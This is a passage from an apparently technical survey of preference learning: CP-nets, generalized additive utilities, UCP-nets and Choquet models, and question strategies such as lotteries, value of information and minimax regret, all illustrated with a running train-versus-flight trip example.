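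This takes eight questions for the trip. The traveller prefers the train both at night with a bed and by day with a seat, so transport has no parent. They prefer to travel at night on a train with a bed but by day on a plane with a seat, so time has a parent, and one more question shows that it is transport. They prefer a bed on the night train but a seat on the day flight, so accommodation has a parent too, and one more question shows that it is time. The assistant has learned the whole network by asking about eight of the twelve swaps, without proposing anything.

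If attributes can have more parents, the learner has to try more contexts, which are combinations of values of the other attributes. With up to two parents per attribute, the contexts must include, for every pair of other attributes, every combination of their values. When there are three other attributes, four of the eight contexts are enough. The number of contexts needed grows quickly with the number of parents allowed but only logarithmically with the number of attributes.

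No method that uses only membership queries about swaps can be attribute-efficient. Suppose a person has no preferences about any of 1,000 attributes. Their CP-net is empty, and one equivalence query would confirm it. A learner that can only ask about swaps needs at least 1,000 questions, because it has to check every attribute in case the person cares about that one.

Simple preferences can also take more questions to learn than complicated ones. Alanazi and colleagues calculate how many swaps it takes to identify a whole network, even when someone who already knows the network picks them. With three yes-or-no attributes and no limit on parents, a network with every possible arrow takes seven swaps, one with a single arrow takes ten, and one with no arrows takes all twelve. This is because proving that a preference depends on nothing requires checking every context, while two different answers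 are enough to prove that it depends on something. Limiting the number of parents in advance avoids many of these checks if the limit is correct.

### How many answers are independent

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. For CP-nets, it is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible combination of answers fits some network in the class, so the answers to some comparisons in the set never determine the answer to another.

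For the trip, we can choose one swap for each of the five rows. Each swap can have either answer, and all 32 combinations of answers give a valid CP-net with the same arrows, so the VC dimension is at least 5. If accommodation could depend on both transport and time, its table would have four rows, and the same argument would give a lower bound of 7.

Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is exactly $2^n - 1$ for acyclic CP-nets over $n$ yes-or-no attributes if there is no limit on parents. With at most $k$ parents for each attribute, it is at least

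$$(n-k)2^k + 2^k - 1,$$

which is the number of rows in the largest such network. For the trip, $n = 3$ and $k = 1$, which gives $2 \times 2 + 2 - 1 = 5$. For 20 attributes, the formula gives 75 with at most two parents, compared with 1,048,575 without a limit.

The upper limit is $2^n - 1$ because, for any $2^n$ swaps, some combination of answers fits no consistent CP-net. If the $2^n$ outcomes are points and each swap is a line between two of them, any $2^n$ lines must form at least one closed loop. One possible combination of answers makes each outcome on the loop better than the one before it, all the way around, so every outcome on the loop would have to be better than itself.

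These results corrected an earlier bound. Koriche and Zanuttini had used a formula for the minimum VC dimension to judge how close their algorithm was to the best possible. With seven attributes and up to six parents each, their formula gives more than 150, but the true value is 127. They seem to have assumed that many attributes can have the maximum number of parents at once. But in an acyclic network, the first attribute has no parents, the second has at most one, and so on. Their algorithm still works and is close to optimal.

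In the worst case, any method that uses both kinds of query needs at least about 0.415 times as many queries as the VC dimension. This bound is weak for small problems. For the trip, it shows only that at least three queries are necessary. It matters more for preferences with many dependencies, where the number of queries must grow exponentially however the questions are chosen.

### Learning from choices already made

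A booking site may have a record of past choices but no way to ask users questions. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that learning a CP-net from such a record is intractable in general. As Alanazi and colleagues describe the result, finding an acyclic network that fits the data is NP-hard even if each attribute has at most two parents and the two outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two attributes.

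Such a comparison is hard to learn from because it can have several explanations. Suppose we know only that a traveller preferred the day train with a seat to the day flight with a bed. A CP-net could explain this by a chain through the day flight with a seat, a chain through the day train with a bed, or a longer chain. Each chain requires different rows, and a row that explains one choice may rule out the explanation of another.

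A swap avoids this problem because it concerns one row of one table. The learner can build the network one attribute at a time, each time adding an attribute whose recorded swaps are consistent given the values of at most $k$ attributes already placed. If some acyclic network with at most $k$ parents per attribute fits the data, the learner can always find another attribute to add until the network is complete, because the first unplaced attribute in that network's order has all its parents in place. The number of possible parent sets grows roughly as $n^k$, which is manageable when $k$ is small.

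Dimopoulos and colleagues give an algorithm for a wider class of comparisons that includes swaps, and prove that the resulting network predicts new comparisons of the same kind well. This does not contradict the negative result about equivalence queries, whose proof applies only when the number of parents grows with the number of attributes. But recorded swaps are probably rare. For example, a traveller choosing between a train and a flight usually also faces differences in price, time and comfort.

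### Missing, wrong and contradictory answers

So far, we have assumed that every answer is correct. Random slips are fairly easy to handle by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. If a traveller answers wrongly 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of three answers is right about 97% of the time. But someone who has misunderstood the question may give the same wrong answer every time.

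Alanazi and colleagues study this harder case, in which an adversary chooses some questions that always get no answer or always get a wrong one. A row with $k$ parents covers $2^{n-1-k}$ swaps. If all of these go unanswered, no method can learn the row. In the trip example, two missing answers about the same row are enough to make it unlearnable.

If the bad answers are spread out, the learner can check each swap against its neighbours, which are swaps of the same attribute in contexts that differ in one other attribute. At most $k$ of the $n-1$ neighbours can truly have a different answer, because only a change in a parent matters, so the learner takes the majority answer. With ten attributes and at most two parents each, this method is guaranteed to work if no swap has more than four unanswered neighbours, or more than one wrongly answered neighbour. Asking nine questions in place of each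 one is a lot of extra work for so little protection against errors. People's mistakes may also cluster, for instance around an attribute they have misunderstood, and the guarantee does not cover that.

Other researchers learn an approximate network instead. *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that processes a stream of comparisons and adds a parent only when the evidence for it is strong enough. It uses the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For example, this bound requires 185 independent observations to estimate how often a traveller chooses night over day to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Labernia and colleagues report that their algorithm is effective on synthetic and real datasets.

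In the related *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* (Labernia, Yger and colleagues, 2018), the contradictions come from differences between users. The algorithm looks for the attributes that affect preferences across the group, which makes a person who consistently disagrees with the majority hard to tell from a source of errors. It was also tested on synthetic and real data.

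### What the results assume about people

In *Learning CP-net preferences online from user queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith (2013) tested a faster, heuristic method on randomly generated CP-nets. The networks it learned agreed with the originals on a high percentage of comparisons outside the training data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) conducted the first empirical study of an algorithm for learning CP-nets, aiming to intrude on the user as little as possible. Tests on random networks are useful for comparing algorithms, but in these tests there is always a CP-net to find. Only people's own answers can show whether their preferences have that form.

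The guarantees for exact learning also require preferences to stay fixed during the questioning. Lambert's concern that labellers' preferences drift and depend on framing applies here too. Swaps make each question easier, but the search for a parent can produce odd combinations. A traveller may never have considered whether they want a bed on a day flight, and may make up a preference on the spot.

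The guarantees also don't cover indifference. A traveller who likes trains and planes equally answers "no" whether the assistant asks if they prefer trains to planes or planes to trains, so the assistant treats the two as incomparable. Koriche and Zanuttini leave open how to learn CP-nets with indifference, partly because these can be contradictory even when they are acyclic. They also leave open how to learn CP-nets with cycles.

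The strongest assumption is that a CP-net implies all of the person's preferences. Suppose our traveller firmly prefers the day flight with a seat to the day train with a bed, the one pair that the five rows leave open. If the assistant asks only about swaps, it never discovers this preference and reports that it has learned the network exactly. Koriche and Zanuttini have another algorithm, for networks with at most one parent per attribute, that accepts any pair as a counterexample. If the traveller gave it this pair, the algorithm would change nothing, because it had already filled in the tables for transport and accommodation, and it would propose the same network again.

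## How does a generalized additive utility represent trade-offs?

The CP-net for the trip cannot represent whether a traveller prefers the day train with a bed or the day flight with a seat. A utility function gives each trip a number, so we can compare any two trips, and these numbers can come from a few small tables.

An additive utility has the smallest tables, one per attribute. Fishburn observed in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) that most procedures for rating people and products rely on this kind of independence between attributes, often implicitly. But an additive utility cannot represent the traveller's preferences, because the preference between night and day reverses when the transport changes.

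An additive utility can also fail when no preference reverses. In *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, Bacchus and Grove (1995) describe a person who always prefers health to illness and wealth to poverty. The person's utility is 5 for having both health and wealth, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone, and 0 for neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. A coin toss between having both and having neither has an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, so an additive utility would have to rate them equally. It could still rank the four outcomes correctly, so the error matters only when the person faces a risk.

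### Adding up small groups of attributes

A generalized additive (GAI) utility is a sum over groups of attributes, and these groups, or factors, may overlap:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_{I_1}) + u_2(x_{I_2}) + \dots + u_m(x_{I_m})$$

Here $I_j$ is one group of attributes, and $x_{I_j}$ is the part of the outcome $x$ that concerns them. For the trip, one factor covers transport and time, and the other covers time and accommodation. Suppose the traveller's two tables are as follows:

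| Transport and time | $u_1$ | Time and accommodation | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| train, night | 8 | night, bed | 2 |
| train, day | 6 | night, seat | 0 |
| plane, day | 3 | day, bed | 0 |
| plane, night | 0 | day, seat | 1 |

A colleague of the traveller has the same tables, except that a day train is worth 4 and a day flight 3.5. Adding the entries gives the utility of every trip for each of them:

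| Trip | Traveller | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| night train with a bed | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| night train with a seat | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| day train with a seat | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| day train with a bed | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| day flight with a seat | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 |
| day flight with a bed | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3.5 + 0 = 3.5 |
| night flight with a bed | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
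| night flight with a seat | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two people agree on all twelve swaps, so they have the same CP-net. They disagree only about the pair that the CP-net does not rank. The traveller prefers the day train with a bed, by 6 to 4, and the colleague prefers the day flight with a seat, by 4.5 to 4.

We can also use these numbers to decide the gamble from the beginning, in which the assistant can book a seat on the day train now or wait for a bed on the night train and risk a seat on the night flight. The traveller values the day train at 7, the night train at 10 and the night flight at 0, so waiting is better only if the chance of getting the night train is above 70%. The colleague values the day train at 5, so a chance above 50% is enough.

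### What the sum demands of a person

Not everyone's preferences have this form. Fishburn (1967) showed in *Interdependence and Additivity in Multivariate, Unidimensional Expected Utility Theory* that a person who maximizes expected utility has a GAI utility over a given set of factors if and only if they are indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginals on every factor. A lottery's marginals on a factor are the probabilities of each combination of values of that factor's attributes.

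A utility of this form implies these indifferences, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each factor's expected value depends only on its own marginals. The theorem adds the converse, that a person with these indifferences must have a utility of this form.

To see what this asks of the traveller, consider two coin tosses:

- a night train with a bed, or a night flight with a seat
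- a night train with a seat, or a night flight with a bed

Both tosses give an even chance of a night train or a night flight, and an even chance of a bed or a seat at night. The traveller must therefore be indifferent between them. The values in the table fit this, since 10 and 0 have the same average as 8 and 2. This indifference means that a bed at night must add the same value on a train as on a plane.

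Some people would not be indifferent. A traveller who dreads sitting upright on a night flight might choose the toss that guarantees either a train or a bed. Someone who thinks a bed matters more on a long train journey than on a short flight would choose the other toss. To represent either person's preferences, the assistant needs a single factor covering all three attributes, which is a table with an entry for every trip.

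Bacchus and Grove, who gave GAI its name, doubt that anyone could find the right factors by considering such lotteries directly. They suggest asking a simpler question about two sets of attributes at a time: if all the other attributes are fixed, does the person care how the values of these two sets are combined? The answers define a graph that links any two attributes that interact even when the rest are fixed. Bacchus and Grove prove that the utility is then a sum with one term for each of the graph's maximal cliques, which are sets of attributes that are all linked to one another and can't be extended with another attribute. The trip's graph links transport to time and time to accommodation, which gives the two factors above.

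The graph cannot distinguish three attributes that interact only in pairs from three that interact jointly, because both cases have a line between every pair. A factor read from the graph would therefore cover all three attributes. With ten values per attribute, that factor has 1,000 entries, although three pairwise tables of 100 entries each would be enough.

### Why a factor means little by itself

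The traveller prefers a night train to a day train by four points with a bed (10 against 6) and by one point with a seat (8 against 7). The preference varies because time also affects the value of the accommodation, so the two-point difference in the traveller's table, which gives 8 to a night train and 6 to a day train, doesn't measure it.

Even the order within a factor can be misleading. If we add 3 to both daytime entries in the transport table and subtract 3 from both daytime entries in the accommodation table, every trip keeps its utility, but the transport table now ranks a day train (9) above a night train (8). Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, describe this as utility flowing from one factor to another through the attributes they share. The same utility function therefore has infinitely many decompositions. Within a table, only differences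 between entries with the same value of the shared attribute stay the same. However we move value between the tables, a train is worth eight points more than a plane at night and three points more by day.

It is easy to make mistakes in these tables, as an example in *Fast Recommendations using GAI Models* (Dubus, Gonzales and Perny) shows. A rail passenger prefers first class in the discount period and second class in the normal period. The table for class and period gives first class one point more in the discount period, but the table for class and smoking always gives second class one point more, so the two classes tie in the discount period. The example would work if the smoking table didn't depend on class and gave smoke-free cars two points more than smoking ones.

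Fishburn's canonical decomposition gives the entries a definite meaning by choosing a reference outcome. Write $x[I]$ for the outcome that agrees with $x$ on the attributes in $I$ and with the reference on all others. For two factors, the decomposition is

$$u_1(x_{I_1}) = u(x[I_1]), \qquad u_2(x_{I_2}) = u(x[I_2]) - u(x[I_1 \cap I_2]).$$

The subtraction prevents the shared attributes from counting twice. With more factors, each new one subtracts its overlaps with the earlier factors, then adds back whatever this has subtracted twice, and so on:

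$$u_j(x_{I_j}) = u(x[I_j]) + \sum_{k=1}^{j-1} (-1)^k \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_k < j} u(x[I_{i_1} \cap \dots \cap I_{i_k} \cap I_j])$$

If the reference trip is the night flight with a seat, the transport factor is the utility of each trip with a seat: 8 for the night train, 7 for the day train, 4 for the day flight and 0 for the night flight. The accommodation factor is the utility a bed adds to a flight, which is $2 - 0 = 2$ at night and $3 - 4 = -1$ by day. The utilities of the four trips with a seat and the two flights with a bed determine those of the two train trips with a bed. The day train with a bed has a utility of $7 - 1 = 6$, as before, and the night train with a bed has $8 + 2 = 10$.

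Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the Decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence Models*, object that these factors still have no clear meaning, because they depend on the order we list them in. Their example is a utility that never falls when any attribute improves, yet has a canonical factor that falls when either of its attributes improves. The objection is fair if someone wants to read the tables as a summary of the person's values, but it does not affect the total utilities, which are all the assistant needs to choose a trip.

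*Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) uses averages instead of a reference outcome. The decomposition is unique once we choose how much weight each value gets in the averages. If all eight trips count equally, the average utility is 5. A train adds 2.75 and a plane subtracts 2.75, while a bed adds 0.25 and a seat subtracts 0.25. Time has no effect of its own because night trips and day trips both average 5. But a time that suits the transport adds 1.25, and accommodation that suits the time adds 0.75. A mismatch in either pair subtracts the same amount. The night train with a bed therefore has a utility of $5 + 2.75 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 10$.

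### Finding the best outcome

To compare two outcomes under a GAI utility, the assistant looks up each outcome's entries and adds them. This is much easier than testing dominance in a CP-net. Finding the best outcome is harder because the factors share attributes, so we cannot always choose the best entry in each.

Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, represent the factors as a network, in which each node is a factor and links join factors that share attributes. The trip's network has two nodes, joined by a link for time. If the network has no loops, the assistant can find the best outcome by variable elimination, which deals with one attribute at a time:

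1. Eliminate accommodation. The best choice at night is a bed, worth 2, and the best by day is a seat, worth 1.
2. Add these values to the transport table. A night train is now worth 10, a day train 7, a day flight 4 and a night flight 2.
3. Eliminate transport. The train is best at both times, worth 10 at night and 7 by day.
4. Choose night, then go back to find the choices that led to 10, which are the train and a bed.

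Here, choosing the best entry in each table would have given the same answer. Gonzales and Perny show why this can fail with a larger example in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty* (2005). The example has eight attributes and 1,440 possible outcomes, and the utility of each outcome is a sum over six factors with 37 entries in total. The best entries of the six factors add up to 49, but they require different values for the same attribute. Variable elimination finds the best possible outcome, which has a utility of 44.

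The amount of computation depends on how the factors overlap. Suppose four attributes form a ring, with a factor for each neighbouring pair. To eliminate one attribute, the procedure must find its best value for every combination of its two neighbours' values, so it considers three attributes together. The treewidth of a network is one less than the largest number of attributes that the procedure must consider together when it eliminates them in the best order. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the treewidth.

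For 20 yes-or-no attributes in a chain, variable elimination never needs a table with more than four entries. If every pair of the 20 interacts, the description is still compact, with 190 factors and 760 entries in total. But variable elimination then has to start with all 20 attributes together, which means more than a million combinations.

Limits on what is available can also increase the treewidth. Dubus and colleagues treat an excluded combination as an extra factor with a value of minus infinity. Suppose again that the night trains are full and the day trains have only beds left. The assistant can now book the day train with a bed for the traveller and the day flight with a seat for the colleague, which it could not do using the CP-net. But excluding a seat on the day train requires a factor that includes all three attributes.

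For large networks, Dubus and colleagues use a simpler function whose value for an outcome is never below the outcome's true utility. Their algorithm lists outcomes in decreasing order of this value and calculates the true utility of each. It stops when the best true utility found so far is at least as high as the simpler function's value for the latest outcome. The result is exact because no later outcome can have a higher true utility.

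### UCP-nets

CP-nets make it easy to find the best outcome but hard to compare two outcomes, while for GAI utilities it is the other way round. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, combine the two so that both tasks are easy. A UCP-net is an acyclic CP-net with a number for each value in each row, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the numbers that apply. The trip's two tables split into three:

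| Attribute | Value of the parent | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | (no parent) | train 6, plane 0 |
| Time | train | night 2, day 0 |
| Time | plane | day 3, night 0 |
| Accommodation | night | bed 2, seat 0 |
| Accommodation | day | seat 1, bed 0 |

The numbers must also agree with the preferences in the CP-net. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman prove that this happens exactly when every attribute dominates its children, meaning that changing an attribute to a worse value lowers the number from its own table by at least as much as it could raise the total from its children's tables. In the trip example, changing the train to a plane lowers the number for transport by 6 and raises the number for time by at most 3. On a train, changing night to day lowers the number for time by 2 and raises the number for accommodation by at most 1. On a plane, changing day to night lowers the number for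 time by 3 and raises the number for accommodation by at most 2.

The condition covers an attribute's children but not its grandchildren, so the colleague's preferences also satisfy it. The transport table in the colleague's UCP-net gives a train 4 more points than a plane. Switching from the day train with a bed to the day flight with a seat loses these 4 points but gains 3.5 for time and 1 for accommodation. The two lower preferences together outweigh the transport preference, although the time preference alone could not.

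Because every attribute in a UCP-net dominates its children, the forward sweep still finds the best outcome, in time proportional to the size of the network. However, some GAI utilities do not satisfy this dominance condition. In an example by Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, two attributes have a utility of 9 or 8 when their values match and 1 or 2 when they do not. Each attribute affects the preference over the other, as with the diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, so neither can be the parent. Merging the two attributes into one solves this, but the merged table can be large. Gonzales and Perny describe a diner whose preferences over main course and wine depend on each other in this way, and who also prefers ice cream after a stew. A GAI utility can represent these preferences with two small factors, one for course and wine and one for course and dessert, but a UCP-net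 would need a single table for the whole meal.

A computer can also find numbers that fit a person's qualitative statements. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2004) does this for several classes of TCP-nets, with factors that follow the structure of the network. The resulting utility makes it easy to sort a database of products. But the traveller and the colleague would make the same five statements, so the computer would have to give them the same utility, which would rank the day train and the day flight wrongly for at least one of them.

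### Between additive and unrestricted utilities

Additive utilities and unrestricted tables are both special cases of GAI. An additive utility has one attribute in each factor, and an unrestricted table is a single factor containing all the attributes. Between them are $k$-additive utilities, which have at most $k$ attributes in any factor, so the trip's utility is 2-additive. For 20 yes-or-no attributes, an additive utility has 21 independent numbers, including a constant. Allowing every pair to interact raises this to 211, allowing every group of three raises it to 1,351, and an unrestricted table has 1,048,576.

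Another compromise is a multilinear utility, in which attributes interact only through products of their separate scores. Gonzales and Perny describe a diner whose preferences it cannot represent. The diner prefers lamb to vegetables with red wine, likes them equally with white, and likes beef least with either. Because lamb and vegetables tie with white wine, a multilinear utility must give them the same score, which makes them tie with red wine too. A GAI factor for food and wine can represent these preferences because it has a separate entry for each combination.

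Choquet models allow interactions between attributes that share a common scale, such as exam marks. They give a weight to every set of attributes instead of only to each attribute separately. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a school that ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. Among students who are weak in mathematics, it prefers those who are better at physics. Among students who are strong in mathematics, it prefers those who are better at languages. One 2-additive Choquet utility that fits this policy is

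$$u = 0.4M + 0.4P + 0.3L - 0.3\min(M,P) + 0.2\min(M,L),$$

where $M$, $P$ and $L$ are the three marks. The negative term means that mathematics and physics partly substitute for each other, and the positive term rewards being good at both mathematics and languages. With 40 in mathematics, a student with 90 in physics and 60 in languages scores 66, and one with those two marks reversed scores 63. With 80 in mathematics, the scores are 74 and 81, so the order reverses. Every term involves at most two subjects, so this is also a GAI utility.

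A Choquet utility can never fall when a mark rises. It therefore suits attributes for which more is always better, but it cannot represent the traveller's preference about time, which reverses depending on the transport. Grabisch and Labreuche consider this restriction acceptable in most decision problems. The restriction also gives the factors some of the meaning they otherwise lack. For any 2-additive utility that satisfies it and whose attributes have finitely many values, they prove that one can choose factors that are never negative and never fall when an attribute improves. A computer can then enforce the restriction by checking each factor separately instead of checking every swap. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, this takes fewer than 1,000 checks instead of more than ten million.

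How much interaction a utility needs depends on the preferences. Herin and colleagues tested several models on six datasets with four to seven attributes. For students' evaluations of lecturers, allowing pairs of attributes to interact reduced the average error by 26% compared with an additive utility, and allowing groups of any size to interact reduced it by 47%. For one person's judgments of job candidates, the reductions were 41% and 76%. On the other four datasets, interactions made little difference or slightly increased the error, though two of these datasets concern computer performance and fuel consumption rather than preferences. The 2-additive Choquet model clearly beat plain linear regression on only one dataset, possibly because the study used only a simple rescaling to make the attributes comparable.

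## What must a person be asked to fill in a generalized additive utility?

The assistant cannot simply ask the traveller for the eight entries in the two tables. Both tables include the time of travel, so adding points to every daytime entry in one table and subtracting the same number from every daytime entry in the other leaves all the totals unchanged. The question "How many points is a day train worth to you?" therefore has no single right answer. The assistant has to ask about options the traveller can compare, and calculate the entries from the answers.

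Plain comparisons between trips show which trip a person prefers but not by how much, so the early procedures use lotteries.

### Lotteries over whole trips

In Gonzales and Perny's procedure, the interviewer asks the person to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery between a better and a worse one, and adjusts the lottery's probabilities until the person is indifferent.

For the trip, the assistant can give the night flight with a seat a utility of 0 and the night train with a seat a utility of 8. Any two numbers in that order would do, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Four lotteries between these two trips then give four more utilities:

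| Certain trip | Chance of the night train at which the traveller is indifferent | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| day train with a seat | 87.5% | 7 |
| day flight with a seat | 50% | 4 |
| day flight with a bed | 37.5% | 3 |
| night flight with a bed | 25% | 2 |

As in the canonical decomposition, these six utilities determine the other two, which are 10 for the night train with a bed and 6 for the day train with a bed. Each probability takes seven yes-or-no questions to find, so the person answers 28 in total, compared with eight easier ones for the CP-net.

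Gonzales and Perny argue that their questions stay simple because the options in each share most of their attributes, but they think it unreasonable to use such questions to fill in a factor with more than three attributes. The procedure works best if the network of factors has no loops, because the answers complete one table after another. If four attributes form a ring, the assistant can merge the factors into larger ones, which makes some questions redundant, or collect all the answers and solve a system of equations at the end.

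Braziunas and Boutilier object that people cannot handle questions about full outcomes when there are more than a handful of attributes. Someone renting a car with 26 attributes would have to keep 26 values in mind, even if only two differed between the options.

However, Gonzales and Perny had a good reason for describing outcomes in full. Suppose the assistant asks a traveller to compare a day train with a lottery between a night train and a night flight, without mentioning the accommodation. A traveller who imagines a seat is indifferent at 87.5%, while one who imagines a bed is indifferent at 50%, because with a bed the three trips are worth 6, 10 and 2. The assistant can't tell which one the traveller imagined.

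### Asking about a few attributes at a time

Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) show that, besides a factor's own attributes, a question about that factor has to mention only the attributes in its conditioning set. This set contains every attribute outside the factor that shares another factor with an attribute inside it. For the factor of transport and time, the conditioning set contains only accommodation, because accommodation shares a factor with time.

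Now suppose the booking also includes a hotel, whose location and price form a separate factor. If the hotel adds $h$ points to every option, the traveller with a seat is indifferent when

$$7 + h = p(8 + h) + (1-p)(0 + h).$$

The $h$ cancels, so $p$ is 0.875 for every hotel. The assistant can therefore leave the hotel unspecified and ask the traveller to assume that it is the same in every case. The number of attributes that can be left unspecified depends on how much the factors overlap, because an attribute's conditioning set includes the other attributes in every factor where it appears.

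Local questions of this kind put each factor on its own scale, from 0 for its worst combination to 1 for its best, with the conditioning set at reference values. If the reference trip is again the night flight with a seat, the two scales are:

- with a seat: night train 1, day train 0.875, day flight 0.5, night flight 0
- on a plane: day with a seat 1, day with a bed 0.75, night with a bed 0.5, night with a seat 0

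To combine the scales, the assistant needs the utilities of the full outcomes at the ends of each scale. This takes at most $2m$ questions for $m$ factors, or $m$ if the reference is the worst outcome of all. The trip takes two questions. If the best of the eight trips has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the night train with a seat has a utility of 0.8 and the day flight with a seat 0.4. The day train with a bed is then worth $0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times (0.75 - 1) = 0.6$, as before.

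That makes six probabilities, two more than Gonzales and Perny need, so the method has no advantage with three attributes. But with 26 attributes in 13 factors, at most 26 questions concern the whole car, and the rest each concern a small part of it.

In 2007, Braziunas and Boutilier replaced the exact probabilities with four types of yes-or-no question. For the trip, the assistant could ask:

- A local comparison: "You will have a seat. Would you rather take the day train than the day flight?"
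- A local bound question: "You will have a seat. Would you take the day train for certain, rather than a 75% chance of the night train and a 25% chance of the night flight?"
- An anchor comparison, between the ends of two factors' scales: "Would you rather have a seat on the night train than a seat on the day flight?"
- An anchor bound question: "Would you take a seat on the day flight for certain, rather than an even chance of the best trip or the worst?"

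In the last two, the assistant would also have to describe the hotel and everything else about the booking.

The traveller and the colleague have the same CP-net but answer the local bound question differently. The traveller, who is indifferent at 87.5%, takes the day train, while the colleague, who is indifferent at 62.5%, takes the lottery. Local comparisons cannot distinguish them, because both people rank the four trips with a seat in the same order, and they also agree on the order of the four flights.

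### Choosing the next question

The assistant rarely needs every number, because it can stop once it knows enough to choose well. Suppose again that the night trains are full and the day trains have only beds left. The assistant doesn't know whether its user has the traveller's preferences or the colleague's. The traveller values the day train with a bed at 6 and the day flight with a seat at 4, while the colleague values them at 4 and 4.5.

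One way to choose a question is by its expected value of information, for which the assistant needs probabilities over the possible utilities. For a question $q$, this value is

$$\Pr(\text{yes})\max_x E[u(x)\mid \text{yes}] + \Pr(\text{no})\max_x E[u(x)\mid \text{no}] - \max_x E[u(x)].$$

If both kinds of user are equally likely, the train has an expected utility of 5 and the flight 4.25, so the assistant would book the train without asking. After asking the local bound question above, it could book the train for the traveller and the flight for the colleague, which raises the expected utility by 0.25 points to $(6 + 4.5)/2 = 5.25$. Asking whether the user prefers a bed to a seat at night would not raise it, because both kinds of user would say yes.

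The other way needs no probabilities. The regret of booking a trip is how much better another available trip could turn out to be, given the answers so far. If $U$ is the set of utility functions that fit those answers, the maximum regret of $x$ is

$$MR(x) = \max_{x'} \max_{u \in U} \,[u(x') - u(x)],$$

and the assistant books the trip for which this is smallest. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* proposed this rule for cases where the assistant knows a person's utilities only roughly. In the example, booking the train risks a loss of 0.5 and booking the flight a loss of 2, so the minimax regret is 0.5 and the assistant books the train. It would do so even if nine users in ten were like the colleague, although the flight would then have the higher expected utility, by 4.45 to 4.2.

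To pick a question, the assistant compares the trip it would book with the alternative that causes the greatest regret. It then asks about the number that could most reduce the difference between them. Sometimes it can show the person the options and ask them to choose. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask a person to choose from. This holds for both expected utility and regret.

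### The car-rental experiments

Braziunas and Boutilier tested both approaches on the rental car problem, which has 26 attributes. The GAI utility for this problem has only 13 factors, each with at most five attributes, and 378 parameters in total.

In the 2005 experiment, the program chose questions by their expected value of information. After 50 local questions, the loss from recommending an imperfect car had fallen by at least half. When the program picked factors and combinations at random, the loss fell by at most a fifth in 100 questions. Halving the loss matters more with the vaguest prior, where the first recommendation was about 13% worse than the best car, than with the most informative one, where it was only slightly more than 2% worse. The program also had the advantages of already knowing the utilities of the full outcomes that set the scales and of using as its prior the distribution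 from which the experimenters drew the users' utilities.

After 20 to 30 questions on average, every question had an expected value of zero, and the program chose questions at random from then on. It looked only one question ahead, so it could not find questions that are useful only in combination.

The 2007 experiment used regret and no longer gave the program the utilities of the full outcomes. Minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions under every strategy except the one based on local comparisons. Braziunas and Boutilier found comparisons very effective for the first ten questions or so. Comparisons are also easier to answer, which suggests starting with them. Only strategies that included questions about full outcomes reduced the regret to zero. The results were similar for a database of 186 apartments.

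All of these users were simulated. They answered without error from a utility function that had exactly the assumed factors. The experiments therefore show that a program can find good questions for a very large problem in about a second, but they don't show how well people answer them.

The lotteries in particular are likely to cause errors. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, cites strong evidence that people systematically depart from expected utility. It shows that the standard questions can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, in which people give probabilities more or less weight than they should. For example, if a traveller treats a 90% chance as if it were 80%, the assistant will record a utility of 0.9 for a trip that is worth 0.8.

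### Learning the numbers from comparisons

An assistant that knows the factors can also learn from ordinary choices between trips. It describes each trip by eight features, one for each entry in the two tables. A feature is 1 if the trip has that combination and 0 if not, so the night train with a bed has a 1 for "train, night" and for "night, bed". The utility is $u(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the features and the weights $w$ are the table entries. To fit the Bradley-Terry model, the assistant finds the weights that best predict the choices from the differences between the two trips' features. This is logistic regression, a standard method that is fast even with thousands of features.

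The Bradley-Terry assumption makes comparisons far more informative, because how often a person chooses an option then reveals how strongly they prefer it. With a seat, the traveller prefers the day train to the day flight by 3 points and the colleague by only 0.5. If neither ever made a mistake, both would always choose the train. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the traveller chooses it 95% of the time and the colleague 62%. But this works only if people are less consistent when they care less, which Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice puts in doubt.

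Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study this kind of learning for weighted sums in general. They distinguish predicting a person's choices from recovering the weights. If the answers contain no errors, a learner can predict new comparisons from the same source after a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features. But it can be impossible to recover the weights from such data. For example, if one option in every recorded comparison was better in every respect, a learner can't tell from the choices which respect matters more.

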